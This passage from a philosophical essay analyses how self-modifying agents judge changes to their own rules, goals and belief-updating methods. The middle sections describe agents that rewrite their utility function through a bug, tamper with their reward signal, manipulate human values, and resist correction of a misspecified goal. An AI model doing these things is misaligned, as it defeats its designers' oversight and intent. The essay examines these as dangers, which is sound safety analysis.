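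Almost any theory that takes consequences into account will favour its own replacement in some situation. For example, a billionaire could offer a million dollars to anyone who stopped following a particular theory. If favouring its own replacement were enough to refute a theory, the billionaire could refute any of these theories by making that offer to its followers.

Newcomb's predictor is less arbitrary than this billionaire, because it pays agents for what they will do, whichever theory leads them to do it. Critics of causal decision theory can therefore say that its followers lose money because of what it recommends about the boxes. The theory's defenders reply that by Wednesday the agents face different opportunities. An agent whose opaque box is empty can get at most $1,000, and gets it by taking both boxes. The dispute is then about whether taking both boxes is rational, and the fact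 that the theory recommends its own replacement does not settle it.

That fact matters more for an agent that can change its own rules. A rule is self-recommending if an agent that uses it to compare rules ranks it at least as high as any rival. Causal decision theory is not self-recommending for an agent that expects to meet predictors, so a designer who installs it cannot count on the agent to keep it, even if it is the correct theory of rational action. If the designer prevents the agent from replacing the theory, the agent will forgo an expected $979,000 each time a new predictor examines the agent and offers it the boxes.

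## Which standards judge a change of rules

On Monday, an agent that follows causal decision theory uses that theory to decide whether to replace it with another rule. If it makes the change, it uses the new rule to decide about the boxes on Wednesday. We could reasonably judge the change by the old rule, because the agent held it when it chose, or by the new one, because the agent has to live by it. The same conflict can arise whenever a change of rules also changes how the agent evaluates rules.

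### Present preferences and the successor's preferences

Doyle met this problem in 1988, when he asked which attitudes an agent should give up to reach a legal state. A test that only counts altered attitudes makes no distinction between giving up Newton's laws and giving up a neighbour's gossip, so he wanted the choice to depend on the agent's own preferences about what to believe. But these preferences are part of the agent's state, so they may differ between the present state and its possible successors. Doyle therefore defined two tests.

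Under predicted judgement, the agent ranks the possible successors by its present preferences and accepts those that rank highest. Under ratified judgement, it accepts a successor only if that successor's own preferences rank it at least as high as its rivals. Doyle borrowed the term from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who had proposed a similar test for decisions. Doyle defined both tests for states, but they also apply to changes of constitution, because a state includes the agent's laws of thought. In that case, the present constitution is one of the candidates.

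Some changes pass both tests. In MacIntosh's example, a nuclear-armed state favours its new preference for retaliation both before and after adopting it. In other cases, the tests give opposite results.

Suppose three gauges measure the river. Each gauge's operator publishes its readings and ranks all three gauges by accuracy. Constitution A contains a law that makes the agent accept everything the first operator publishes. Constitutions B and C contain the same law for the second and third operators. The agent wants accurate readings, so it ranks the constitutions by following the gauge ranking of the operator it currently believes.

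| Constitution in force | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | A | B | C |
| C | C | A | B |

Under predicted judgement, an agent that starts with A moves to B. It then believes the second operator, who considers the first gauge the best, so it moves back to A and never chooses C. Under ratified judgement, A and B both fail, because an agent using either one ranks the other higher. Only C passes, and it would pass even if the third operator had invented all of the third gauge's readings.

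Moving back and forth is sometimes better than staying put. Suppose that under A or B the agent values a day under its first choice at 2 and a day under its second choice at 1, and that each change subtracts *c*. Two days without a change, both under its second choice, are worth 2. Changing and then changing back is worth (2 − *c*) + (1 − *c*) = 3 − 2*c*, which is more than 2 if *c* is below 0.5. If *c* is between 0.5 and 1, an agent that looks only one day ahead will change every day, although staying put is worth more by the standards of both A and B.

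An agent that looks further ahead can better satisfy its present preferences by moving to B and entrenching it. It then loses *c* once and gets 2 every day. But an agent that started under B would entrench A for the same reason. Predicted judgement can thus favour removing a successor's power to judge for itself, and the result depends on which rules the agent started under.

### Requiring both tests

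Ratified judgement would prevent this reversal, and predicted judgement would keep an agent under A or B from adopting C. Requiring a change to pass both tests would achieve both results, but an agent under A would then have no option that passes, because B passes only the predicted test and C passes only the ratified one.

This can happen because the tests check different things by different standards. With finitely many candidates and a complete, consistent ranking, predicted judgement always accepts at least one. Ratified judgement assesses each candidate by that candidate's own preferences, so it may accept all of them or none. For example, neither remaining constitution would ratify itself if the third operator went out of business, but all three constitutions would ratify themselves if every operator ranked its own gauge first.

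If no option passes both tests, the agent could keep its present constitution, but here that is A, which fails both. It could instead choose the self-ratifying constitution it ranks highest, which is C, but C comes last under both A and B. It could also accept any self-ratifying constitution that it ranks above its present one, but there is none if it starts from A. All three ways of combining the tests still require deciding which constitution's standards take priority.

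Ratification is also easier than it sounds. In Doyle's formal definition, a successor passes if it ranks no rival strictly above itself. A constitution that is indifferent among all the candidates passes, and so does a state with no preferences at all. Ratification shows that a constitution is stable by its own standard, but it is weak evidence that the standard is good.

### What happens when an agent can change its goals

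Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study these standards in a model where the agent can change its goals or its way of choosing. At each step *t*, the agent acts and then receives an observation, called a percept. One part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the utility function or policy for the next step. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. A utility function assigns each history a value between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies utility by a discount factor γ < 1 for each step it has to wait.

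Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. Its initial utility function, u₁, equals the latest reward. The agent discovers a bug that allows it to replace this function with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it calculates the value of an action:

- A hedonistic value function evaluates each future step by the utility function that the agent will have then.
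- An ignorant value function uses the present utility function, but assumes that the present policy will choose all later actions, whatever the agent changes.
- A realistic value function also uses the present utility function, but assumes that the policy the agent changes to will choose the later actions.

For the realistic agent, the value of an action *a* after a history *h* is

Q(*h*, *a*) = E[u(*h*′) + γV(*h*′, π′)].

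Here *u* is the present utility function, *h*′ is the history after the action and the next percept, and *V* is the value of continuing with the new policy *π*′. The ignorant version replaces *π*′ with the present policy.

Some invented figures show the difference. Let γ be 0.9, so that a constant utility of *x* per step adds up to a discounted total of *x*/(1 − 0.9) = 10*x*. The agent earns an average reward of 0.6 while it tries to win and 0.1 once it no longer cares about winning. It can change its utility function while making one last move aimed at winning.

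| Value function | Keep u₁ | Change to a constant 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The realistic agent expects 0.6 from its last serious move and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from the careless play that follows. It keeps its goal, while the hedonistic agent replaces its goal and the ignorant agent has no reason to prefer either option.

Everitt and colleagues prove a general theorem for each case. A policy that always installs the constant function has the highest possible hedonistic value. For an ignorant agent, two policies that differ only in one modification have the same value, so it may accidentally change itself into something harmful. If a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will choose actions as good, judged by u₁, as those the initial policy would have chosen.

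The proof of the last theorem works one step at a time. Suppose the agent considers a new policy that would choose a worse action after some possible percept. Because the agent gives every percept a positive probability, this mistake lowers the expected value of adopting the policy, so an optimal agent doesn't adopt it. The guarantee covers only histories that can arise from the agent's actual choices, so a policy it adopts might still act badly in situations the agent never reaches.

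Bill Hibbard had proved a weaker proposition in 2012. As Everitt and colleagues describe it, it establishes that some optimal policy never modifies itself, and it assumes that the agent modifies itself only when it has a strict incentive to. The assumption matters because ignorant agents also have an optimal policy that never modifies itself. In the table, keeping u₁ and destroying it are both optimal for the ignorant agent. The later theorem covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties.

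The realistic value function is a form of predicted judgement that forecasts the successor's behaviour correctly. The hedonistic value function relies on the successor's preferences but is not ratified judgement. The constant function ratifies itself because it is indifferent between all options. The chess function also ratifies itself, since it assigns 6 to keeping itself and 1.5 to being replaced. Ratified judgement therefore permits either function.

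The hedonistic agent goes further and compares the constant function's 10 with the chess function's 6. This comparison has no meaning in ordinary decision theory. As Doyle explains in his 1992 survey, multiplying all of a utility function's values by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the choices it leads to. Doubling the chess function's values would not change any moves, but it would raise the value of honest play from 6 to 12, above the constant function's 10.

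### Changing the reasoning rules while the goals stay fixed

The theorem about realistic agents has little direct bearing on how an agent could improve its reasoning, because it assumes that the agent already chooses optimally and that computation uses no resources. Under these assumptions a new reasoning rule can at best equal the old one, so the driver would gain nothing by adopting a rule about his car. Everitt and colleagues note that some modifications are useful because they save computing time while leaving behaviour essentially the same. Their agent is free to make such changes because its utility function does not penalise self-modification.

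The distinction between the value functions is more useful here, because similar mistakes can occur even when the goals never change. Suppose the agent that banned itself from overriding gauge K considers repealing the ban. With the earlier figures, if it repealed the ban, it would override 220 reports in every 1,000 and lose 80 overall.

A realistic assessment of repeal is therefore −80. An ignorant agent would assume that it will keep accepting reports as it does now, so it would put the effect of repeal at 0. The agent could also judge repeal by the beliefs it will have when it overrides each report. It will expect each override to gain 4, so all 220 would seem to be worth 880. All three assessments use the same gains and losses, but they differ in whether the agent predicts its own behaviour and in which beliefs it uses to evaluate the results.

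An agent considering a change to its reasoning rules should therefore predict what it will do under the new rule and judge the consequences by its fixed goals and its best current evidence. In this example, that evidence is its record of past reports. But any mistakes in the agent's current beliefs will also affect this judgement, and the agent may remove the rule that would have corrected them.

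Everitt and colleagues point out this danger for rules of exploration, which make an agent occasionally try actions that look inferior. Even an agent that acts optimally by its own beliefs may explore too little to discover that those beliefs are wrong. Designers can add random exploration, but this usually lowers the utility the agent expects, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. Suppose a designer gives the gauge agent a law to inspect K after every fiftieth report. If the agent is convinced that K is sound, it will judge the inspections not worth the effort and repeal the law, and it may then not find out if K later cracks.

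### The argument for goal preservation

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently intelligent systems will tend to protect their goals from change. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions also pursue it, so having the goal gives the agent a reason to preserve it. The argument is plausible, but it depends on several premises that do not follow from intelligence alone.

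One condition is that the agent evaluates a change by its present goals. The hedonistic chess agent does not, and it would give up chess even if it predicted every consequence correctly. Another condition is that the agent foresees how a change will affect its later behaviour. The ignorant agent does not. It cares about winning at chess but may still replace that goal, because it expects to keep playing well without it.

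The argument also depends on the premise that keeping a goal is the best way to achieve it. This is usually true when only the agent's later actions matter, but can be false when others respond to what the agent wants. In MacIntosh's example, a nuclear-armed state reduces the expected harm by ceasing to care only about harm. In the toxin puzzle, an agent satisfies its original preferences better if it comes to prefer drinking the toxin. Both agents satisfy the first two premises and still have reason to change their goals.

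The theorem of Everitt and colleagues excludes these cases by assuming that an agent's percepts do not depend on its modifications to itself. The assumption fails in the brain scanner case, where the agent gets the money only if it has changed, and when an enemy can tell whether the agent would retaliate. The theorem is therefore no evidence that preserving an agent's goals is best when others can observe them.

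A further premise is that the agent has no goals about its own goals. In the formal model, utility functions cannot refer to modifications, so an agent cannot dislike a desire it has, as people often do. Doyle describes someone who wants a quiet life but finds that it interferes too much with other desires. Such a person can go on frustrating one desire or another, or give one up to satisfy the rest. Someone who gives one up decides entirely by present preferences, but these include preferences about which desires to have.

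Learning about one's goals need not be a further exception, because the designer can give an agent the fixed goal of satisfying people's values, whatever they turn out to be. Discovering more about those values would then change the agent's beliefs about how to achieve its goal, but not the goal itself. Everitt and colleagues observe that a realistic agent whose utility function instead changes as it learns what people value will want to stop learning, because each change is a loss by its present function.

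This solution raises the question of whose values count, and at what time. An agent that must satisfy people's future values could make its task easier by changing those values, much as the hedonistic agent makes its own goal easier. To avoid this, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) proposes a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at another. If the agent evaluates later outcomes from the perspective of earlier people, it gains nothing by making later people easier to please. However, people may also change their values for good reasons, and Hibbard discusses systems that adapt as human values evolve.

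Where Omohundro's premises hold, goal preservation serves the agent's present goals, whatever they are. If the designer specified u₁ incorrectly, a realistic agent will resist correction for the same reason that it refuses to exploit the bug in the chess program. The theorem also doesn't rule out an agent tampering with its percepts. The chess agent could leave its utility function alone and alter the chess program to give full rewards for lost games, which would achieve its goal as written but not as the designer intended.

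### An agent whose standards conflict

In all these results, the agent has a single utility function at any one time. According to Hibbard, a utility function can express the preferences defined by a set of rules and resolve conflicts between the rules. But this requires the agent's preferences to be complete and transitive. Transitivity means that if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it also likes X at least as much as Z. An agent with several standards may have no complete and transitive overall ranking, even if each standard provides one.

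The agent that had to believe Thursday's report could keep its law about K, amend it to allow for faults at the time of a report, or repeal it and judge each report. Suppose it has three standards:

| Standard | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | repeal | amend | keep |
| Protection against wishful thinking | amend | keep | repeal |
| Economy of memory | keep | repeal | amend |

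Judging each report carefully is the most accurate method, but it lets the agent reject unwelcome reports. The amended law guards against this better than the existing law, under which recording a fault today would also let the agent disregard every earlier report. Without a law, the agent stores a verdict on each report. The existing law requires only one mark for a current fault, while the amended law requires two records for each report, its date and K's condition on that date.

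If the agent follows the majority of its standards, it prefers amending to keeping, repealing to amending, and keeping to repealing. It could therefore amend the law, repeal it and then readopt the original, with two of its three standards favouring each step. This circle arises even though the agent's standards stay the same throughout, whereas in the example of A and B they changed as it moved.

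In *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories*, Doyle and Wellman (1991) study this problem for default reasoning. Researchers had proposed several criteria for choosing between default conclusions, such as giving priority to the more specific rule. Each criterion can be seen as a preference among states of belief, and a reasoner that follows it selects the states it most prefers. When defaults support incompatible conclusions, as in the case of Richard Nixon, Doyle and Wellman trace the conflict to inconsistent preferences about what to believe.

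One might hope for a universal theory that combined all the criteria. But *Impediments to Universal Preference-based Default Theories* adapts results from social choice theory, which studies how groups combine their members' preferences, to prove that every such theory violates at least one reasonable principle of rational reasoning. The best-known result of this kind is a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. With standards in place of voters, it applies to any method of combining the rankings of two or more standards over at least three options. No method can meet all of the following conditions:

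- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a complete and transitive overall ranking.
- If every standard ranks X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall ranking of X and Y depends only on how the standards rank X and Y.
- No single standard always prevails over all the others.

An agent can escape the theorem by giving up any one of these conditions, but each choice has a drawback. Doyle notes that voting can give rational results when the rankings are single-peaked, which means that the options lie along a line and each standard ranks them lower the further they are from its top choice. Keeping, amending and repealing the law form such a line, since they leave progressively more to the agent's judgement. The rankings by accuracy and protection fit this pattern, but economy of memory ranks amending, the middle option, last. If it ranked amending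 second and repealing third, amending would beat both alternatives. An agent that relies on single-peaked rankings has no method for other cases, and it may face one as soon as it adopts a new standard.

If the agent gives up a complete ranking, it can leave two options unranked whenever its standards disagree about them. In the example they disagree about every pair, so the agent gets no guidance. Doyle suggests calling a choice reasonable if it is best under at least one way of filling the gaps in the agent's preferences. By this test, keeping, amending and repealing the law are all reasonable. If the agent gives up transitivity instead, it may keep switching among the three options, following the cycle that majority voting produced.

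The agent could also award points for each rank, but then how two options compare depends on which other options are included. With 2 points for first place, 1 for second and none for third, all three options score 3. Now suppose the agent thinks of a clumsier version of the amended law, which every standard ranks just below the original amendment. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places, amending scores 6, repealing 5, keeping 4 and the clumsy version 3. Amending wins because the agent thought of an option it would never choose. This is a serious defect for an agent that generates its own candidate rules, because a biased search could settle the result before the agent compares any options.

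Giving up the condition about unanimity is hardest to defend, because the agent might then refuse a change that all its standards favour. The remaining possibility is a lexicographic ordering, in which one standard prevails and the others only break ties. Doyle and Wellman interpret their results as showing that, if reasoning follows preferences among states of belief, we cannot expect to do much better than such rigid priorities. The method is consistent and easy to apply, but it ignores the size of gains and losses. An agent that puts accuracy first would repeal its law for the slightest gain in accuracy, even if it then had to spend most of its time judging each report.

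Arrow's theorem assumes that the standards supply only rankings. If the agent can also say how much accuracy it would give up to save a given amount of memory, it can put all its standards on one scale and add them up. An ordinary utility function does this, and it is the best way to avoid Arrow's result when the agent has such exchange rates. But the choice of rules can depend on these rates, so the agent needs some basis for setting them.

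Doyle thinks an agent can act without first resolving its conflicts, by selecting a consistent part of its attitudes for each decision. He compares the possible methods to systems of government, each with its own advantages and opponents, and finds no generally accepted standard for choosing between them. An agent that selects afresh each time may amend a law to improve accuracy, then restore it the next day to save memory. It could prevent this by adopting a law about how to select, but it would then have to judge that law too, by standards that may also conflict.

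### Why these values and not others

At the end of his 1988 report, Doyle asks by whose values an agent should choose its own development. He answers that it must use the values it has inherited or adopted, but observes that it may also ask, "Why these and not others?" Neither of his tests can answer this question. Predicted judgement presupposes the present values. Those values might pass the test of ratified judgement, but so would constitution C.

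Doyle adds that one can easily see how an agent might reach a state in which removing all its values and beliefs is rational. He mentions the Buddha's advice to abandon all desires to avoid suffering, though he thinks people usually revise their desires piece by piece. An agent that strongly dislikes having frustrated desires might first give up one it can rarely satisfy, then the next most troublesome one, and so on until it wants only to be free of frustration. Having no desires at all satisfies that preference as well as any other state would, so the agent may also drop this last desire and the beliefs it no longer has any use for.

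The final change, which removes the agent's last preferences, passes both tests. The agent's present preferences rank no alternative higher, and after the change it would have no preferences by which to rank one higher. The rules also permit this empty state unless the designer has entrenched something. Any reason to stop earlier must come from the values the agent still holds, and it can also ask why it should judge by those values and not by others.

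## Choosing rules of belief for their expected accuracy

An agent that asks why it should judge by its present values can say more about its rules of belief, because beliefs can be true or false. It can compare these rules by how accurate it expects each one to make its beliefs. Philosophers who study such comparisons mostly consider credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1.

### Three responses to a rain signal

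Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain tomorrow. Tonight it will receive a signal, "rain" or "dry", that is right 80 per cent of the time whatever the weather, and it has to decide now how to respond to each. It measures the inaccuracy of a credence *x* in rain by its squared error, which is (1 − *x*)² if it rains and *x*² if it doesn't.

One possible rule is conditioning. Under this rule, the agent's new credence in a proposition X after learning E is its old conditional probability,

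p(X | E) = p(X and E)/p(E).

The probability of rain and a "rain" signal together is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the probability of a "rain" signal is 0.5, so after a "rain" signal the agent's credence in rain becomes 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. After a "dry" signal, the same calculation gives 0.2, so the agent's credence in the signalled weather is 0.8 in both cases. The agent could instead ignore the signal or treat it as certain.

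| Rule | Credence in the weather signalled | Error if the signal is right | Error if it is wrong | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the signal | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Treat it as certain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Ignore it | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

No other response does better than conditioning. If the agent gives the signalled weather a credence of *x*, its expected error is

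0.8(1 − *x*)² + 0.2*x*² = 0.16 + (*x* − 0.8)²,

which is lowest when *x* is 0.8.

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, prove the general result. An updating rule U assigns a set of credences U(E) to each piece of evidence E that the agent might receive. If p(*s*) is the agent's present probability for a state of the world *s*, and A measures the accuracy of credences in that state, the expected accuracy of the rule is

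Σ_E Σ_{*s* in E} p(*s*) A(U(E), *s*).

The response to one piece of evidence affects only that evidence's part of the sum, so the agent can find the best response to each piece separately. Within E, the weights p(*s*) are proportional to the conditional probabilities p(*s* | E), so the best response to E is the credences with the highest expected accuracy under p(· | E). If the accuracy measure ensures that every probability function has the highest expected accuracy by its own probabilities, the best response is p(· | E).

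*Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) describes a parallel argument by Brown, in which credences are valuable for the actions they lead to. Conditioning again maximises expected utility, but other rules may equal it. Suppose the agent loses 1 unit of utility by carrying an umbrella and 10 by getting wet, so it carries the umbrella whenever its credence in rain exceeds 0.1. If it conditions, it always carries the umbrella and loses 1. If it treats the signal as certain, it leaves the umbrella at home after a "dry" signal and loses ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.2 × 10 = 1.5 on average. If it ignores the signal, it loses 1, the same as if it conditions, although ignoring the signal is the least accurate of the three rules by squared error.

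### What the proof assumes

An accuracy measure is strictly proper if every probability function expects itself to be more accurate than any alternative. Squared error is strictly proper, but the plain distance between a credence and the truth is not. Measured by distance, a credence of 0.8 in the signalled weather has an expected error of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, while a credence of 1 has an expected error of 0.2. An agent minimizing expected distance should therefore treat the signal as certain.

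Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, explains that Greaves and Wallace also have a result that does not assume a proper measure. Under this result, the agent should work out its conditional probabilities and adopt the credences that have the highest expected accuracy according to them. With plain distance, that means calculating 0.8 and then adopting 1. A defender of conditioning therefore needs a reason to prefer proper measures. The natural reason is that the evidence supports 0.8 and a good measure should not penalise the agent for believing what its evidence supports. But this reason relies on evidential support, which the argument from accuracy was meant to explain.

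The proof also assumes that the agent will carry out its plan. An agent that plans to condition but then treats each signal as certain has an expected error of 0.20. It won't notice the mistake at the time, because once its credence is 1 it expects an error of 0. A law of thought that set the credence automatically would prevent this. But the proof doesn't count the effort of calculating, so a cruder rule may still be better to adopt when conditioning takes much longer.

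### When an agent can mistake its evidence

Schoenfield points out two further premises. The propositions the agent might learn must form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true, and the agent must be certain that whatever it learns is true. Together, these premises imply that the agent will learn one of these propositions if and only if it is true.

Schoenfield doubts that every rational agent meets these conditions. Someone about to turn on the radio might learn that it is raining in Singapore, but it might also be raining there without their learning it. Schoenfield proves that in such cases the most accurate rule is to condition on the proposition that one has learned P, rather than on P itself.

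Suppose, using invented figures for her example, that the probability of rain is 0.5 and that the radio reports rain on half of rainy days and otherwise produces static. If hearing static counts as learning nothing, a listener who conditions on what she learns stays at 0.5 after hearing static. Under Schoenfield's rule, she moves to 1/3 because she takes into account that she learned nothing, which is twice as likely on a dry day as on a rainy one. Her expected squared error is then about 0.167, compared with 0.188 under ordinary conditioning.

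A defender of conditioning can reply that the listener did learn that she heard static, and that conditioning on this also gives 1/3. Schoenfield answers that the reply works in general only if people learn nothing except facts about their own experience and never miss any of those facts. But a listener may fail to notice that a reporter has a British accent or pauses before "Singapore", and small children seem to learn about the world before they can think about their experience.

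The agent may also learn something false. Suppose the agent with the rain signal misreads it one time in ten. Its reading is then right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Conditioning on the signal it thinks it saw still gives a credence of 0.8, while conditioning on the fact that it read the signal that way gives 0.74 and a slightly lower expected error.

Schoenfield accepts that her rule makes the agent certain of what it has learned. But an agent that can misread a signal might also be wrong about what it has learned, and then it could not reliably follow her rule. Dmitri Gallow, in *Updating for Externalists* (2021), accepts that an agent's evidence may not settle what that evidence is. He rejects conditioning for such agents and looks for the learning dispositions that would maximise their expected accuracy. This approach suits an agent choosing its own laws, because it can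 only adopt rules it is able to carry out.

### Rules that recommend themselves

In all these results, the agent calculates expected accuracy from its own probabilities. Suppose a second agent thinks someone has wired the signal backwards, so that it is right only 20 per cent of the time. This agent also conditions on the signal, so its credence in the weather signalled is 0.2. Each agent expects an error of 0.16 from its own rule and 0.52 from the other's. If the signal is actually right half the time, both will have an average error of 0.34, and they would do better to ignore it.

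*An Accuracy‐Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* defends conditioning without relying on such expectations. If an agent's credences and its plan for updating don't fit together as conditioning requires, some other combination of credences and plan would be more accurate however the world turned out. But both agents pass this test, since each plans to update its own probabilities by conditioning.

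In *Immodest Inductive Methods*, Lewis (1971) compares the problem to choosing a consumer magazine when the magazines also rank one another. A reader would have to know which magazine to trust before she could rely on its ranking to choose one. Lewis calls a method for forming credences immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any rival. Such a method is a self-recommending rule, with accuracy as the standard.

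Lewis argues that an agent should trust only self-recommending methods. If it trusts a method that gives a rival higher expected accuracy, and it wants accuracy, it should switch to the rival. It may then have to switch again, so self-recommendation is necessary for what he calls "stable trust". But he denies that it is sufficient, citing a fortune-teller who looks into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing is reliable and sees the answer "Yes".

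Her method recommends itself because she uses the ball to check the ball. Any error that makes its other answers wrong can also make its answer about itself wrong. A method can therefore recommend itself by its own estimates and still be unreliable, because reliability depends on how those estimates compare with the world. Doyle's ratified judgement has the same weakness.

Even among respectable methods the test can favour a bad one. Lewis applied it to a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had studied, which estimate how likely the next case is to be of a given kind. If *m* of the *s* cases observed so far were of that kind, and there are *k* kinds, the estimate is

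(*m* + λ/*k*)/(*s* + λ).

A higher λ makes the agent more cautious, because the agent adds λ imaginary cases, divided equally among the kinds, to the cases it has observed. Suppose the agent has checked one report from gauge K, and it was right. There are two kinds of report, right and wrong, so with λ = 2 the agent adds one imaginary case of each and gives the next report a 2/3 chance of being right. With λ = 0, it is certain the next report will be right.

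Using Carnap's measures of squared error, Lewis calculated that exactly one value of λ recommends itself on any given sample. When all the observed cases are alike, or there are none, that value is 0, which makes one certain after a single observation. Lewis thought such certainty plainly unreasonable, so he preferred to change the accuracy measure rather than give up the requirement that a method recommend itself. Spielman, in *Lewis on immodest inductive models*, objected that Lewis had formulated his equations wrongly and that, once they are corrected, every admissible value of λ recommends itself. In that case, the test does not help to choose among these methods.

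Adam Elga puts the requirement to another use in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010). On a conciliatory view of disagreement, an agent should move its opinion towards that of anyone equally capable and well informed who disagrees with it. But if the disagreement is about the conciliatory view itself, following the view means moving towards a rival. Elga's solution is to conciliate on other subjects and stand firm on how to respond to disagreement. He argues that this exception is justified because every fundamental method must be firm about its own correctness, since a method that recommended a rival in its place would give incoherent advice.

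The argument explains why an agent may exempt its most basic rule from revision under that same rule, but it doesn't establish which rule deserves the exemption, so the fortune-teller could claim it too.

### Mistakes about what rationality requires

Rationality itself might settle which rule to use. In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum argues that a mistake about what rationality requires is always a mistake of rationality. He restricts this claim to truths that an agent can know a priori, without evidence from experience. An agent with misleading records about the rain signal might rationally believe that the signal is right 90 per cent of the time. But by Titelbaum's thesis, no evidence could make it rational to hold a false theory of how to respond to such a signal.

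Titelbaum's main premise is that akrasia (holding an attitude while believing that rationality forbids it) is irrational. In the simplest case, suppose that rationality requires attitude A in the agent's situation but also permits the agent to believe that A is forbidden. Then some rationally permissible state contains this belief. That state must also contain A, because A is required, so it is akratic and the premise rules it out. This argument covers only an agent that thinks a required attitude is forbidden in its present situation, so Titelbaum needs further steps to reach the general thesis.

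He supports it by comparison with logic, where removing a requirement on a single proposition can also remove a requirement of consistency. Suppose a theory lets an agent doubt that if all humans are mortal, then Socrates, a human, is mortal. The agent could then be more confident that all humans are mortal than that Socrates is. This example is a reply to those who might object that rationality only requires beliefs to fit together, and should not dictate what an agent believes about any particular proposition.

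A serious reply is to reject the premise about akrasia, as Allen Coates does in *Rational Epistemic Akrasia* (2012). Suppose the agent correctly calculates a credence of 0.8, and an expert who has never misled it then says that rationality requires certainty whenever a signal is right more than 75% of the time. The expert is wrong, but such testimony is normally good grounds for belief, even about a theorem. The testimony adds no information about the weather, so the agent's evidence seems to support both a credence of 0.8 and the belief that this credence is irrational.

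Titelbaum has to deny that the testimony makes this second belief rational. He can soften the verdict, because he evaluates combinations of attitudes and does not blame the agent for holding them. But the reply still shows that a careful agent can fail to meet the standard his thesis sets. The thesis also gives little help in choosing a rule, because an agent with a false theory of rationality will agree that mistakes about rationality are irrational and conclude that its rivals are making them.

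### Believing for other reasons

An agent can also want things other than accuracy from its beliefs. Pascal argued that belief in God is the better bet, because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite loss. The wager doesn't make God's existence more probable. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.01, the expected squared error is 0.0099 for a credence of 0.01 and 0.99 for full belief. Pascal advised people who could not believe at will to behave as believers do until belief followed. An agent that can revise its constitution might simply adopt a law requiring the belief.

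William James made a more limited claim in *The Will to Believe* (1896). He allowed people's feelings to decide what they believe only when the evidence cannot settle the question, both answers are real possibilities for them, the choice matters greatly, and they cannot avoid making it. He also pointed out that seeking truth and avoiding error are different aims. Suppose believing something gains an agent *t* if it is true and loses it *f* if it is false, while suspending judgement gains nothing. Believing is then worthwhile if the probability of truth exceeds *f*/(*t* + *f*). This threshold is 0.5 when *f* equals *t*, and 0.9 when *f* is nine times *t*. Two agents that care only about truth can therefore reasonably adopt different rules if they weigh errors differently.

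In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1987) extends practical reasons to everyday assumptions. He describes defaults as "preferences in favor of making specific assumptions" and connects them with both Pascal's wager and James's argument. He reasons that an agent's existing beliefs alone cannot determine which inferences are worth making, since that also depends on what the agent wants. This argument is convincing about which questions to consider, but less so about which answers to accept.

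By Doyle's figures, assuming that his car works is the better choice whenever the probability that it works is above one in ten. A driver could turn the key while keeping a credence of 0.11 that the car will start. If he believes outright that it works, he may promise a friend a lift, and he will break that promise about eight or nine times in ten. The calculation covered only the effort of starting and checking the car, but the belief affects everything else he plans. An agent that assumes things because they are useful should therefore limit each assumption to the purpose that justified it, or include all its later uses in the calculation.

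### False beliefs that make other beliefs more accurate

An agent that cares only about accuracy might gain by believing against its evidence if doing so made enough of its other beliefs more accurate. Hilary Greaves tests this possibility in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013) with cases in which an agent's credences influence the facts.

In one of them, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. If that credence is *x*, his expected squared error is *x*(1 − *x*). This is 0 whether he is certain he will succeed or certain he will fail, so accuracy gives him no reason to prefer the belief that would get him across. His wish to survive does give him a reason, and James's argument is strongest in this case because the belief would be true if Bob held it.

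Her hardest case involves Emily, who can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse. They can read her mind, and each will come out with probability 1 − *x*/2, where *x* is her credence that the child in front of her is there. If she is certain that the child is there, each of the ten will come out with probability one half. Her best option is then to give each a credence of 0.5, for a total expected error of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she is instead certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out, and she can be certain of that too. She is then completely wrong about one child and exactly right about the other ten, for a total error of 1.

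Emily's disbelief lowers her total error, but it seems clearly irrational. Greaves and Wallace's proof does not cover her case, because it assumes that the probabilities of the states do not depend on the agent's credences. Giving more weight to the child she can see would not always solve the problem. With ten children in the summerhouse, Emily should believe her eyes if the child she sees counts more than 2.5 times as much as each of the others. With *n* children the threshold is *n*/4, so any fixed weight would be too small if there were enough children.

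Someone who values only total accuracy could accept that Emily should disbelieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* contrasts treating accuracy as the only basic virtue with the view that a good credence matches the support its evidence gives it. On the latter view, Emily's disbelief is a bad credence, whatever its effects. Carr (2019) argues that the accuracy arguments for conditioning succeed only under a non-consequentialist theory of epistemic decisions. Such a theory could compare Emily's possible credences while holding the ten children's behaviour fixed. Certainty that the child is there would then always be best, because it is the most accurate credence about that child and the comparison ignores its effect on the other ten.

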